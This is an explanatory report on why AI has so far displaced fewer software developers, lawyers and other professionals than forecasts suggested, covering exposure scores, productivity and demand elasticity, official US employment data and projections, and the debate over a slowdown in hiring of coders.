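# Why AI Has So Far Displaced Fewer Software Engineers, Lawyers and Other Professionals Than Forecast

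## What exposure to AI measures and how productivity affects employment

Software engineers, lawyers, accountants and many other professionals work largely in text and code, which the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT can also produce. Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, economists have ranked occupations by how much of their work such models could do, and these professions rank near the top. Some AI executives went further and forecast heavy job losses. By late 2026, total employment in the professions had mostly held steady or grown, at least in the United States, where most of the data come from. But firms were hiring fewer young people, and some related occupations had shrunk.

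The rankings measure exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation, or in a group within it, because AI does their work. In public debate, people often treat exposure as if it were a forecast of displacement.

### Occupations as lists of tasks

Counting the tasks AI could do requires a list of the tasks in each occupation. The US Department of Labor sponsors a database of these tasks called O*NET. Version 31.0 has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, with ratings of how important, relevant and frequent the tasks are. In the copy of the list on the website VaView, lawyers' core tasks include negotiating contracts and drafting wills, deeds and leases, while presenting a case to a judge and jury is a supplemental task.

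The lists can mislead. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) noted that the list for software developers is mostly about designing software and meeting clients, which makes developers seem to do only a little coding. They overrode the data and classified developers as coders by hand. Any score based on the lists inherits oddities like this.

### From tasks to a score

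The most widely used scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. For each task they asked whether a person with access to a language model could finish it in half the time or less, at equal quality. "Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. Every task gets one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves little or no time, or the work gets worse.
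- E1, direct exposure: a general chatbot at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure with added software: the chatbot alone falls short, but someone could build a tool on top of it that at least halves the time.

Eloundou and colleagues concede that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high partly because they guessed that actual time savings would be smaller than their estimates. Human annotators and an early version of GPT-4 did the labelling.

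Each job then gets three scores based on these labels. The low score counts only E1 tasks, the high score counts E1 and E2 tasks in full, and the middle score, which is the default, counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks as half. Core tasks usually count twice as much as supplemental ones. Here is the middle score for an invented job, a contracts manager with five tasks.

| Task | Weight | Label | Credit | Weight × credit |
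|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft standard clauses | 2 (core) | E1 | 1 | 2 |
| Check new contracts against the firm's past deals | 2 (core) | E2 | ½ | 1 |
| Negotiate with suppliers in person | 2 (core) | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summarise new regulations for colleagues | 1 (supplemental) | E1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inspect delivered goods | 1 (supplemental) | E0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | | 4 |

With half credit for the E2 task, the exposure score is 4/8, or 50%. It is 3/8 (about 38%) with no credit and 5/8 (about 63%) with full credit. If negotiating fills 60% of the manager's week and the other tasks take 10% each, weighting the tasks by time lowers the half-credit score to 25%, although neither the job nor the AI has changed.

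These choices greatly change the national totals. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) kept the 2023 labels and varied only the credit given to tasks that need added software. The number of American workers in occupations that score above 50% is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The right figure can't be determined from data, because it depends on how much a tool that nobody has built yet should count today.

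The labels are also unreliable. GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed about 81% of the time on whether a task belonged in E1, but such agreement is easy to reach when both place most tasks outside E1, and the correlation between their answers was only 0.22. The annotators knew language models well and came from a narrow range of occupations. When Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks again and adjusted the results to reflect actual use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the estimated exposure of court reporters fell from 96% to 21%, while that of paralegals rose from 53% to 86%.

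Some newer scores measure observed exposure, which also accounts for how much people use AI for an occupation's tasks. In Anthropic's version, as Mouchel and colleagues describe it, a task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in a sample of Claude's work-related traffic and scored at least one half on the 2023 scale. Uses in which Claude does the task itself count for more than those in which it assists a person. One company's traffic doesn't include what people do with other products, and many lawyers use specialised legal ones.

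### Why a high score is not a forecast

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI, and about 19% could see at least half affected. They stated explicitly that "affected" covers both AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one. But the economist Imas complains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear "80% exposed" picture 80% of the job disappearing.

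An average exposure score also does not show how exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) note that when a technology takes over only a few tasks, workers move their time to the rest, which reduces the loss of demand for their labour and can even reverse it. When it takes over nearly all of an occupation's tasks, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, demand for the workers drops sharply. Exposure can also differ between workers who share the same score. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) notes that junior staff tend to have a narrower set of tasks than experienced colleagues. AI may therefore cover most of a trainee's week and only part of a partner's.

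There is some direct evidence that the standard scores predict little. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) converts three of them, including the one from Eloundou and colleagues, into scores for whole firms, then follows the firms' job postings after the release of Claude Code 2.0. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. After controlling for other differences between firms, the paper found no statistically significant relation between any of the three scores and later growth in postings, but it did find one for a separate measure of exposure to agents. The weakness may therefore lie partly in these particular scores and not in the general approach of scoring tasks.

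### How higher productivity can raise or lower employment

If workers spend two-thirds of their time on tasks that AI lets them do in half the time, the same work takes two-thirds as long, and output per worker rises by 50%. Whether the employer then needs fewer people depends on how much more work comes in.

Employment, L, equals output, Q, divided by output per worker, A:

L = Q / A

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives what follows from this when markets are competitive. The price of the product is the wage divided by A, so with a constant wage the price falls in step with productivity. How buyers respond depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If e is constant, the quantity sold grows in proportion to A^e. Dividing by A gives employment:

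L is proportional to A^(e−1)

With the 50% gain, A rises from 1 to 1.5 and the price falls by a third. If the elasticity is 1.5, buyers want 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, times as much. Each worker produces 1.5 times as much, so employment rises by about 22% (1.84/1.5 ≈ 1.22). If the elasticity is 0.5, buyers want only about 1.22 times as much and employment falls by about 18%. If it is exactly 1, demand rises by the same proportion as output per worker and employment doesn't change.

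Employment in American textiles first grew as productivity rose, then fell. Labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew rapidly. Makers of broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains some of the later losses, but Bessen attributes them mainly to demand responding less to price as a product gets cheaper. When cloth is expensive, people have many unmet uses for it, but once they own enough clothes and curtains, a further price cut sells little more. A profession whose employment now grows with productivity could therefore eventually stop growing in this way.

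The simple formula relies on strong assumptions, including that labour is the only cost and that firms pass their savings on to customers. If wages make up 60% of the price of a service, and rent, insurance and computing the other 40%, the same 50% gain in productivity lowers the price by 20% instead of a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment then falls by about 7% instead of rising by 22%. A firm that doesn't change its prices, and so sells no more than before, needs a third fewer people.

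The formula also doesn't hold if AI takes over the whole job. Bessen's A represents technology that makes workers more productive, and he leaves out complete replacement because he considers it rare. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI fills whole positions. In that simulation, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points even at an elasticity of 1.5, and displacement nearly disappears only at elasticities of 4 and 8.

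There are few reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for professional work. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond 2026), a report from OpenAI, gives figures for some 900 occupations, but they come from asking a language model how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%, and Richmond calls them rough indicators. Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products around cheaper code.

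### Four meanings of job loss

People who argue about whether AI has caused job losses are often counting different things. Suppose a firm has 100 accountants, ten of whom leave each year, and without AI it would hire twelve and finish the year with 102. If it adopts AI, dismisses five people and hires seventeen, it has made layoffs but still finishes with 102. If it dismisses nobody but slows hiring to ten, it stays at 100 accountants, two fewer than it would have had without AI. If it hires only four, it shrinks to 94, also without layoffs.

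Layoffs get the most attention but are hard to interpret, because the employer usually supplies the explanation. According to a review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

Slower hiring is harder to notice than layoffs because the people it hurts never had the job. TechInformed reported that Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but did find tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring accounts for about 60% of the jobs lost at an elasticity of 1.5, and layoffs account for the rest.

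To claim that AI has left fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been, a researcher needs a counterfactual, an estimate of employment without AI. Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders while growing or shrinking as it actually did. Coder employment kept rising after ChatGPT appeared, but with this control its annual growth was about 3% lower than before. Small annual gaps add up, so an occupation that grows by 2% a year instead of 5% has about 8% fewer jobs after three years than it would have had, though still more than it started with. The cause is harder to establish, because a researcher can easily attribute to AI the effects of anything else that held back the same occupation in those years. The Brookings review mentions pandemic over-hiring and suitability for remote work as candidates.

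The simplest of the four tests is whether an occupation has fewer jobs than before, which takes only two headcounts. The American steel industry had over 500,000 production workers in 1958 and 100,000 in 2011. That drop alone does not establish that technology was responsible. An occupation can also go years without losing jobs while employing far fewer people than it would have without the technology.

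### Candidate explanations

Several factors could explain why the professions have not had large job losses so far. The tasks in a job may be bundled, meaning they depend on one another so closely that separating them, or automating only some, loses much of their value. Demand may be elastic enough that clients buy more as the work gets cheaper. Licensing laws, which reserve certain work for people who hold a qualification, may keep AI from doing that work on its own. Legal liability for harm caused by faulty work may require a person who can answer for mistakes. AI may not yet have been capable enough to do the work, or firms may not yet have used it widely enough for an effect on employment to show.

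## What was forecast for professional jobs, and how the forecasts have scored

Some forecasts about AI and professional jobs estimate the probability that machines could do an entire occupation. Exposure rankings estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could affect, and several were published with a warning that they do not predict job losses. Company executives have made the strongest claims, forecasting that large numbers of jobs will disappear within a few years.

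### Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation

The best-known estimate from before the era of chatbots is that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, released it in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2017. With help from machine-learning experts, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and on nine O*NET ratings of what a job requires, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and counted those above 70% as high risk.

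| Occupation | Probability of automation (Frey and Osborne) |
|---|---|
| Lawyers | 3.5% |
| Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% |

The 94% for paralegals is the model's estimate of the probability that computers could take over the occupation, not the share of paralegals who would lose their jobs. Frey and Osborne thought this could become possible in perhaps a decade or two. They did not try to estimate how many jobs would go, because that also depends on things like wages and regulation.

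Frey and Osborne gave lawyers and developers low probabilities of automation because they thought computers would struggle with perceiving and handling objects, creative work, and social skills such as persuasion. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argue that AI has since narrowed the gap with people in all three areas. They cite an experiment in which several language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against about 56% for people, though taking such a test is very different from calming an angry client. The professions have kept their jobs, as the low probabilities suggested they would, but the original reason for those probabilities has become weaker.

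The estimate looks much less accurate for paralegals so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) profile *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* gives 376,200 jobs for 2024, eleven years after Frey and Osborne released their figures. But the estimate's two-decade period runs to 2033, so it is too early to call it wrong.

### Exposure rankings put professionals near the top

Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in lower-paid jobs that need less education. Rankings built around newer forms of AI largely reversed this. The economists Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans asked online survey workers whether each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and translation, was related to the abilities that jobs require. Managers, analysts and lawyers ranked near the top because professional work draws heavily on reading, reasoning and writing. In the ranking by Eloundou and colleagues,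 which is based on time saved on tasks, much professional work also scored at least as high as clerical work.

In 2023 economists at the bank Goldman Sachs produced the figures that the press quoted most. According to SQ Magazine's summary, they estimated that AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide and tasks that take up 25% of American working hours. They put the share of tasks open to automation at 46% in office and administrative support, 44% in legal work and 37% in architecture and engineering.

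Goldman's forecast counted full-time equivalents, so four people who each had a quarter of their work automated would count as one job, even if all four stayed employed. Goldman expected AI to replace only about 7% of American jobs and to assist with 63%.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published two rankings that differ on how exposed lawyers are to AI. Its *AI and Employment* listed legal professionals among the occupations most exposed to recent advances in AI, along with managers, scientists and engineers. A newer OECD index measures the gap between what AI can do and what a job requires. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks*, legal occupations have the second-widest gap, at 5.8, behind community and social service work at 6.4. Clerical work is the most exposed.

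The two rankings can both be accurate, because AI has improved quickly at reading and reasoning, which lawyers do a lot of, and may still be far from able to do everything a lawyer has to do. But they would give a reader opposite impressions of whether lawyers are at risk. On the newer index, if AI's cognitive abilities rose by a single level on the OECD's scale, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, finance and parts of management.

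### Executives' forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The forecast had not come true by May 2026, the early end of that range, and the late end is May 2030. Employers have been hiring fewer young people, which is the direction Amodei expected, but the change amounts to far less than half of entry-level jobs.

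This forecast will be hard to score even in 2030. Amodei said that AI "could" do this and gave no probability, so it is unclear how surprised anyone should be if it doesn't happen. Official statistics also have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so people who define those jobs differently may reach different verdicts.

Other executives have been vaguer about the date or about what will disappear. Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, said in mid-2025 that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States, but he set no deadline, so employment figures cannot prove him wrong. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and others who work at a computer within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. Because his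 forecast is about tasks, it could come true without a matching loss of jobs. The most famous forecast about a single profession is the one the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made about radiologists in 2016, and its five-year deadline has passed.

Forecasts about tasks have so far been more accurate than forecasts about jobs. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Most companies have not moved that fast. But according to Broady and colleagues, Spotify has announced that most of its developers no longer need to write code, and that their job is now only to review what AI has written.

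### Employment from 2019 to 2024

Broady and colleagues checked two sets of scores against the change in employment between 2019 and 2024. One set was Frey and Osborne's, and the other came from Microsoft researchers who analysed 200,000 conversations that Americans had with the company's AI assistant, Copilot, in 2024. An occupation scores high on the Microsoft measure if people often use Copilot for the kinds of activity the job involves, and if Copilot usually succeeds and can handle a large part of the activity. The Microsoft team had listed the 40 occupations with the highest scores and the 40 with the lowest. Broady and colleagues compared employment in the 70 of these that they could match to Frey and Osborne's list.

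| Group of occupations | Change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|
| Highest Copilot scores | +4% |
| Lowest Copilot scores | −1% |
| High Frey–Osborne risk (70% or more) | −3% |
| Moderate Frey–Osborne risk (30% to 70%) | −6% |
| Low Frey–Osborne risk (below 30%) | +8% |

Occupations with a low Frey–Osborne risk grew on average and the others shrank, so the 2013 estimates appear to have done better than the newer scores. But the figures for the three risk groups are simple averages over occupations, in which a tiny occupation counts as much as one with millions of workers. In the high-risk group, employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the group's average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. Results also varied widely within the group. Telemarketers, with a 99% probability of automation, lost 51% of their jobs, while technical writers,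 at 89%, gained 9%.

The paper's finding that the occupations most suited to AI, as measured by their Copilot scores, grew faster over the full five years depends heavily on the starting year. In 2020 the pandemic cut employment by 9.5% in the low-scoring occupations, many of them manual, and by only about 4% in the high-scoring ones, which explains much of the five-year difference. The finding does not hold between 2022 and 2024, roughly ChatGPT's first two years. Employment then grew by nearly 6% in the low-scoring occupations and by less than 2% in the high-scoring ones, where it fell slightly in the final year. Part of this gap may be due to manual work recovering late from the pandemic.

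A more basic limitation is that the study leaves out lawyers, paralegals and software developers, because it includes only occupations from the two ends of the Copilot ranking. Employment rose by 29% for personal financial advisers and by 26% for management analysts, the closest occupations it includes. The data also end in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Broady and colleagues say their comparison cannot show whether AI caused any of the changes.

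### Which white-collar jobs grew up to 2025

In an August 2026 analysis, the labour economist Gad Levanon used a newer release of the official employment survey, with figures for 2025. The survey covers about 1.1 million workplaces and takes occupations from employers' payrolls. An occupation can shrink simply because its industry is shrinking, so Levanon compared each occupation's growth with that of the industries that employ its workers. He did this for 2015–19 and 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years.

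| Occupational group | Annual growth, 2015–19 | Annual growth, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations specialties managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |
| Life scientists | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Business operations specialists | +4.3% | +3.1% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Office and administrative supervisors | +1.2% | −2.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |

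All these rates are relative to the average job, which Levanon sets at zero. The 2.5% for lawyers therefore means that their employment growth exceeded the average by 2.5 percentage points, after allowing for industry. Some of the apparent acceleration in law and engineering may come from slower growth in other occupations.

Levanon gives figures for computing jobs only for the later period, because their official categories changed in 2018. Software developers grew by about 2% a year and data scientists by about 17%, while computer programmers, web developers and software testers declined. In these statistics, developers design software, and programmers mostly write code to someone else's design.

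Levanon then compared job growth in 29 white-collar groups with two rankings of exposure to AI. If exposed occupations were losing jobs, the correlation should be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for the ranking by Felten and colleagues and +0.05 for the one by Eloundou and colleagues. Levanon concludes that the rankings were wrong about the order in which occupations would lose jobs.

The correlations are too imprecise for a conclusion quite that strong. With 29 groups, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.4 when the measured one is +0.05, and from about −0.1 to +0.6 when it is +0.28. The data rule out a strong tendency for exposed groups to shrink, but not a weak one. The analysis also covers only about 46% of employment, because the method doesn't work for occupations found almost entirely in one industry. The adjustment for industry also removes any slowdown in hiring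 that AI causes across a whole industry.

Levanon attributes the pattern to "codifiability", meaning how completely a job can be reduced to a process that someone can specify and check. If AI takes over the codifiable part of a record clerk's job, little remains, whereas a manager still has to persuade people and answer for decisions. This explanation fits the table well, but Levanon developed it after seeing the results, and the case of secretaries, who went from −2.5% a year to +0.9%, shows how flexible it is. He suggests that earlier technology had already removed the codifiable part of their work, and concedes that this is an after-the-fact reading.

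Levanon also made testable predictions. He expects employment of claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators to start falling within two to three years, and he expects pressure to reach paralegals and junior analysts. The first three occupations were still growing or roughly flat in the 2025 data, so a fall would support the idea.

Levanon's figures also show how much can change after a study's data end. Market research analyst jobs, one of the successes in the comparison by Broady and colleagues, grew 27% from 2019 to 2024. In Levanon's figures for 2023–25, that growth had almost stopped.

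### The economy-wide mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looked for effects of AI on the share of American workers in each occupation. In an article for Brookings, the researchers explained that large-scale automation by AI should reduce the number of people working in the occupations at greatest risk. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, they found mostly stability. A Budget Lab report that Fortune (2026) quoted in February still called anxiety about AI's effects on the labour market "largely speculative".

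This is good evidence against the claim that AI was already causing mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence about any single profession. The United States had 864,800 lawyers in 2024, according to BLS's *Lawyers*, or about half a percent of all jobs. If half of them lost their jobs and moved to other occupations, the national mix of occupations would shift by only a quarter of a percentage point. Software developers make up about 1% of jobs. Heavy job losses in either profession could be hard to see in the national mix, so the headcounts for each one are more useful.

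### Official projections to 2035

In August 2026 BLS published an AI exposure ranking alongside its new ten-year employment projections. The ranking, explained in BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combines five existing measures. Three are estimates of what AI could do, including those by Felten and colleagues and by Eloundou and colleagues. The other two are based on records of how people use Claude and Copilot. BLS converted every score into a percentile rank, took the median rank within each of the two types, and sorted 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure.

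TechInformed reported that 206 occupations are in the top exposure category, including customer service representatives and web developers. Although both are in the same category, BLS expects customer service to lose 5% of its jobs, or 141,800, by 2035 and web development to grow by nearly 4%. Web development may be a poor example of resilience, however, because Levanon found that its employment declined between 2023 and 2025.

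Projections for the main professions show modest growth. BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects that developer employment will grow by 10%, or 174,700 jobs, between 2025 and 2035, compared with 3.5% for all occupations. Two rounds earlier, BLS had projected 17.9% growth over ten years. The outlook for lawyers has barely changed. BLS projected growth of 5.2% for 2023–33 and 4% for 2024–34, and The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026) gives the newest figure as 5%.

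Paralegals have a weaker outlook. BLS projected growth of 1.2% for 2023–33, then a gain of only 600 jobs on a base of 376,200, or about 0.2%, for 2024–34. It named AI as one reason, because AI speeds up research and document preparation. These projections are much milder than Frey and Osborne's 94% probability of automation might suggest, although they and BLS agree that paralegals face more risk than lawyers.

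These numbers are weak evidence against the executives' forecasts, because BLS's assumptions rule out much of what the executives predict. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that technology and productivity advance at their historical pace. BLS warns that its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. BLS also assumes full employment in the final year of the projections, so its model cannot produce a scenario with 10% to 20% unemployment.

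BLS adjusts its projections for individual occupations when it sees convincing evidence that AI will change those occupations. Most of these adjustments are in computing, media, business administration and legal services, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. But the adjustments are conservative, so the projected 10% growth in developer jobs is best read as an estimate of what would happen if AI's effects resembled those of earlier technologies.

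### Where exposure rankings are at fault

BLS states that its exposure categories are not forecasts of employment, wages, productivity or adoption. People who read such a ranking as a forecast are mistaken, and it is unfair to blame the ranking for failing to predict job losses.

The rankings do have faults, though. All five measures that BLS combined treat the tasks or abilities in a job as independent. If a lawyer has to read a contract closely in order to negotiate it, automating the reading may save less than the score implies. Levanon adds that accountability for a result is a feature of a position, not a task, so task lists omit it. A ranking that leaves it out can rate a records clerk and a manager about equally, even though employers would find the clerk far easier to replace.

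The scores are also out of date, because the three estimates of what AI could do are based on capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier, before coding agents could carry out long projects. Percentile ranks also don't measure overall progress. If AI became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranks and the BLS categories would stay the same.

A study that finds no link between exposure to AI and employment is only weak evidence that AI hasn't displaced workers. Suppose two occupations have the same exposure score and 100,000 workers each. AI eliminates 10,000 jobs in the first, and cheaper services create 10,000 in the second. Average employment at that exposure score hasn't changed, so the study finds no effect, even though 10,000 people have lost their jobs to AI.

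## Software developers: employment and the demand for software

If AI were displacing a profession quickly, the effect would probably show first in software development. Jobs in computing and mathematics make up 3.4% of the American workforce, but Crane and Soto report that they accounted for over a third of the queries in Anthropic's first published sample of Claude's traffic, nearly all of them about programming. The United States still has more software developers than it had before ChatGPT, though it is harder to know how many it would have had without AI.

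### Counting developers

Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, puts the number of American developers at 2.5 million in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers were a larger share of the population in 2025 than in 2021, so population growth doesn't account for the rise.

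Other counts are much lower. Data USA's *Software developers* gives 2.02 million for 2024, and BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 1.69 million for May 2025. The BLS survey collects data from employers, so it misses the self-employed, but they explain little of the gap. BLS's projections include them and still start from only 1.72 million developers in 2025. Job titles probably matter more. Bessen's monthly figure appears to come from the government's household survey, in which people describe their own work, whereas employers sort their staff into official categories.

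The sources also give different growth rates for developer employment, so the true rate is uncertain. Bessen's figures imply more than 5% a year since late 2022, while the employer data that Levanon used show only about 2% a year between 2023 and 2025. The employer survey is slow to reflect changes because BLS pools six rounds of answers collected over three years. The household survey has a smaller sample and more noise.

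### Output per developer

Bessen measures productivity as the value of software produced in the United States, adjusted for price changes, divided by the number of developers. Productivity by this measure grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025.

Even at face value, this acceleration is small so far. Three years of growth at 6.0% instead of 3.9% leave output per developer only about 6% above the old trend. Bessen cites case studies in which AI raised developers' productivity by 30%, 50% or more. Either most of those gains have not reached the national figures, or they apply to particular tasks and are smaller when measured in finished software. Bessen calls the recent data "only suggestive", which seems right because they cover only three annual changes.

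A 6% gain is also too small to have a clear effect on employment. It would cut the number of developers by about 3% if the price elasticity of demand were 0.5, and raise it by about 6% if the elasticity were 2. The disagreement between the household and employer surveys could hide either change.

Bessen adds that real software output has grown by about 9.3% a year, but doesn't state over which years. The figure fits better as an average for 2003 to 2025 than as a recent rate. Output per developer grew by about 4.2% a year from 2003 to 2025, which would leave about 4.9% a year for growth in the number of developers. Subtracting the recent 6.0% productivity growth instead would leave only about 3% a year, but Bessen's own headcount grew by more than 5% a year after 2022.

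### Bessen's explanation

Bessen attributes the growth in jobs to elastic demand. Better tools make software cheaper and new products possible, and customers respond by buying so much more that employers need more developers.

AI would be the latest in a long series of tools that make developers more productive. Bessen lists automated testing, cloud computing and open-source software among the earlier ones. Between 2003 and 2025, output per developer rose by about 150% while the number of developers grew, and Bessen finds it hard to see why "a mere 50 percent improvement" from AI would have a different effect.

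AI could have a different effect if it brings gains faster. The earlier gain took 22 years, which gave companies time to think of new products and customers time to want them. Even at the recent rate of 6.0% a year, a 50% gain takes about seven years. If AI delivered that gain in two years, firms could need fewer developers until demand caught up, even if demand is very elastic in the long run.

Bessen also accepts that the response of demand to lower prices could weaken permanently. This had happened in textiles by the middle of the twentieth century, after cheaper cloth had created jobs for over a hundred years, and steel and cars went through a similar change. The same would happen in software if few customers wanted new or better programs.

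Developers could also lose their jobs while demand for software was still growing, if AI produced it with no human labour. Bessen thinks this is unlikely in the near future because people still have to design products and check that the software does what the design requires.

### Measuring the slowdown among coders

Crane and Soto reach a less favorable result with a broader group of workers. O*NET rates the importance of computer programming to most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5. Crane and Soto match these ratings to the occupations in the household survey and classify an occupation as a coding occupation if it scores above 2.76. Developers, whom they add by hand, make up only about 37% of the group. The rest include computer programmers, web developers, database administrators and some physicists. The whole group accounts for 3.7% of American workers.

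The results are sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Computer scientists and web developers, who make up a third of the group, are included with a score of 2.78, only slightly above the 2.75 of computer and information systems managers, who are excluded. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates kept the same sign, but about half lost statistical significance.

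Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. The slowdown alone is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because the software business faced other problems in 2022, including rising interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom in online services. Crane and Soto therefore estimate how many coders there would have been if coder employment had grown at the same rate as other employment in the same industries.

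Suppose coders work in only two industries, with 100 in software firms and 100 in banks. Over a year, software firms increase their other staff by 10% and banks increase theirs by 2%.

| | Software firms | Banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders at the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Growth in other staff | 10% | 2% | |
| Expected coders after a year | 110 | 102 | 212 |
| Actual coders after a year | 103 | 101 | 204 |

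Employment of coders grew by 2%, 4 percentage points less than the 6% expected from growth in their industries. If software firms had cut all their staff by the same proportion, expected employment of coders would have fallen too, so the slump would not have counted as specific to coders.

Crane and Soto repeat this calculation for each month and industry and link the results into a continuous series. They then test whether coders began to fall behind that series faster after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Coders were already falling behind by about 1 point a year before the release, and they fell behind by about 4.2 points a year afterwards. The difference, roughly 3 points a year, is the headline estimate of the slowdown. Crane and Soto found no consistent slowdown when they ran the same test on the occupations with the least AI use, which makes a general problem in the labour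 market a less likely explanation.

### Doubts about the estimate

A change in tax law is a serious rival explanation. From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for research spending, which generally includes developers' salaries, over several years. This made developers more expensive almost exactly when ChatGPT appeared. Studies disagree about whether the change reduced research spending. Crane and Soto found the slowdown in industries with few coders too, where the tax change should have mattered less, and they treat this as some evidence against the tax explanation.

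The timing also only partly fits an AI explanation. The gap between actual and expected employment widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which makes sense if employers waited to see what the models could do. But a statistical test placed a break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI. If AI did cause the slowdown, firms may have held back on hiring because they expected productivity gains they had not yet achieved.

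The 3-point estimate may be too high. In industries where at least a tenth of the workers are coders, Crane and Soto's estimates imply that the expected number of coders kept growing by nearly 6% a year after ChatGPT. Yet payroll data, which they consider a better gauge of employment levels, show total employment in a similar set of industries falling by 1% a year. Noise in the household survey may have inflated the expected number. A constant error would cancel out, because the estimate depends on a change in growth. But comparing coders with the payroll totals gives a slowdown of only one or two points a year in these industries, compared with Crane and Soto's 3.6. This comparison is rough because it mixes two surveys.

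Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2026) raise another objection in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They suggest that some missing coders may have started their own businesses, where the study wouldn't count them. This objection looks weaker, because the household survey includes self-employed people and Crane and Soto use payroll data only to scale the totals. Still, a developer who founds a company may report their occupation as chief executive, and would then drop out of the count of coders.

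### The figure of 500,000 jobs

The claim that AI has reduced the number of coding jobs by half a million also comes from Crane and Soto's study. They start with about 158 million American jobs in November 2022, of which coders held 3.7%, or about 5.8 million. Reducing that number by 3% a year for three years gives 5.8 million × 0.97³, or about 5.3 million, a difference of roughly 500,000.

The figure therefore measures growth that didn't happen, and the number of coders rose. Crane and Soto decline to conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the missing coders would have found work in other occupations, perhaps as managers who now use AI to write some code themselves. The calculation also leaves out any jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

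The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* repeated that warning but got other details wrong. It reported that, after the adjustment for industry, programmer employment "is still falling by about three percentage points a year", when it was coders' employment growth that had slowed by that much relative to the counterfactual. The headline also says growth nearly halved, but in the published estimates the raw growth rate fell by about four-fifths.

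### How both findings can be true

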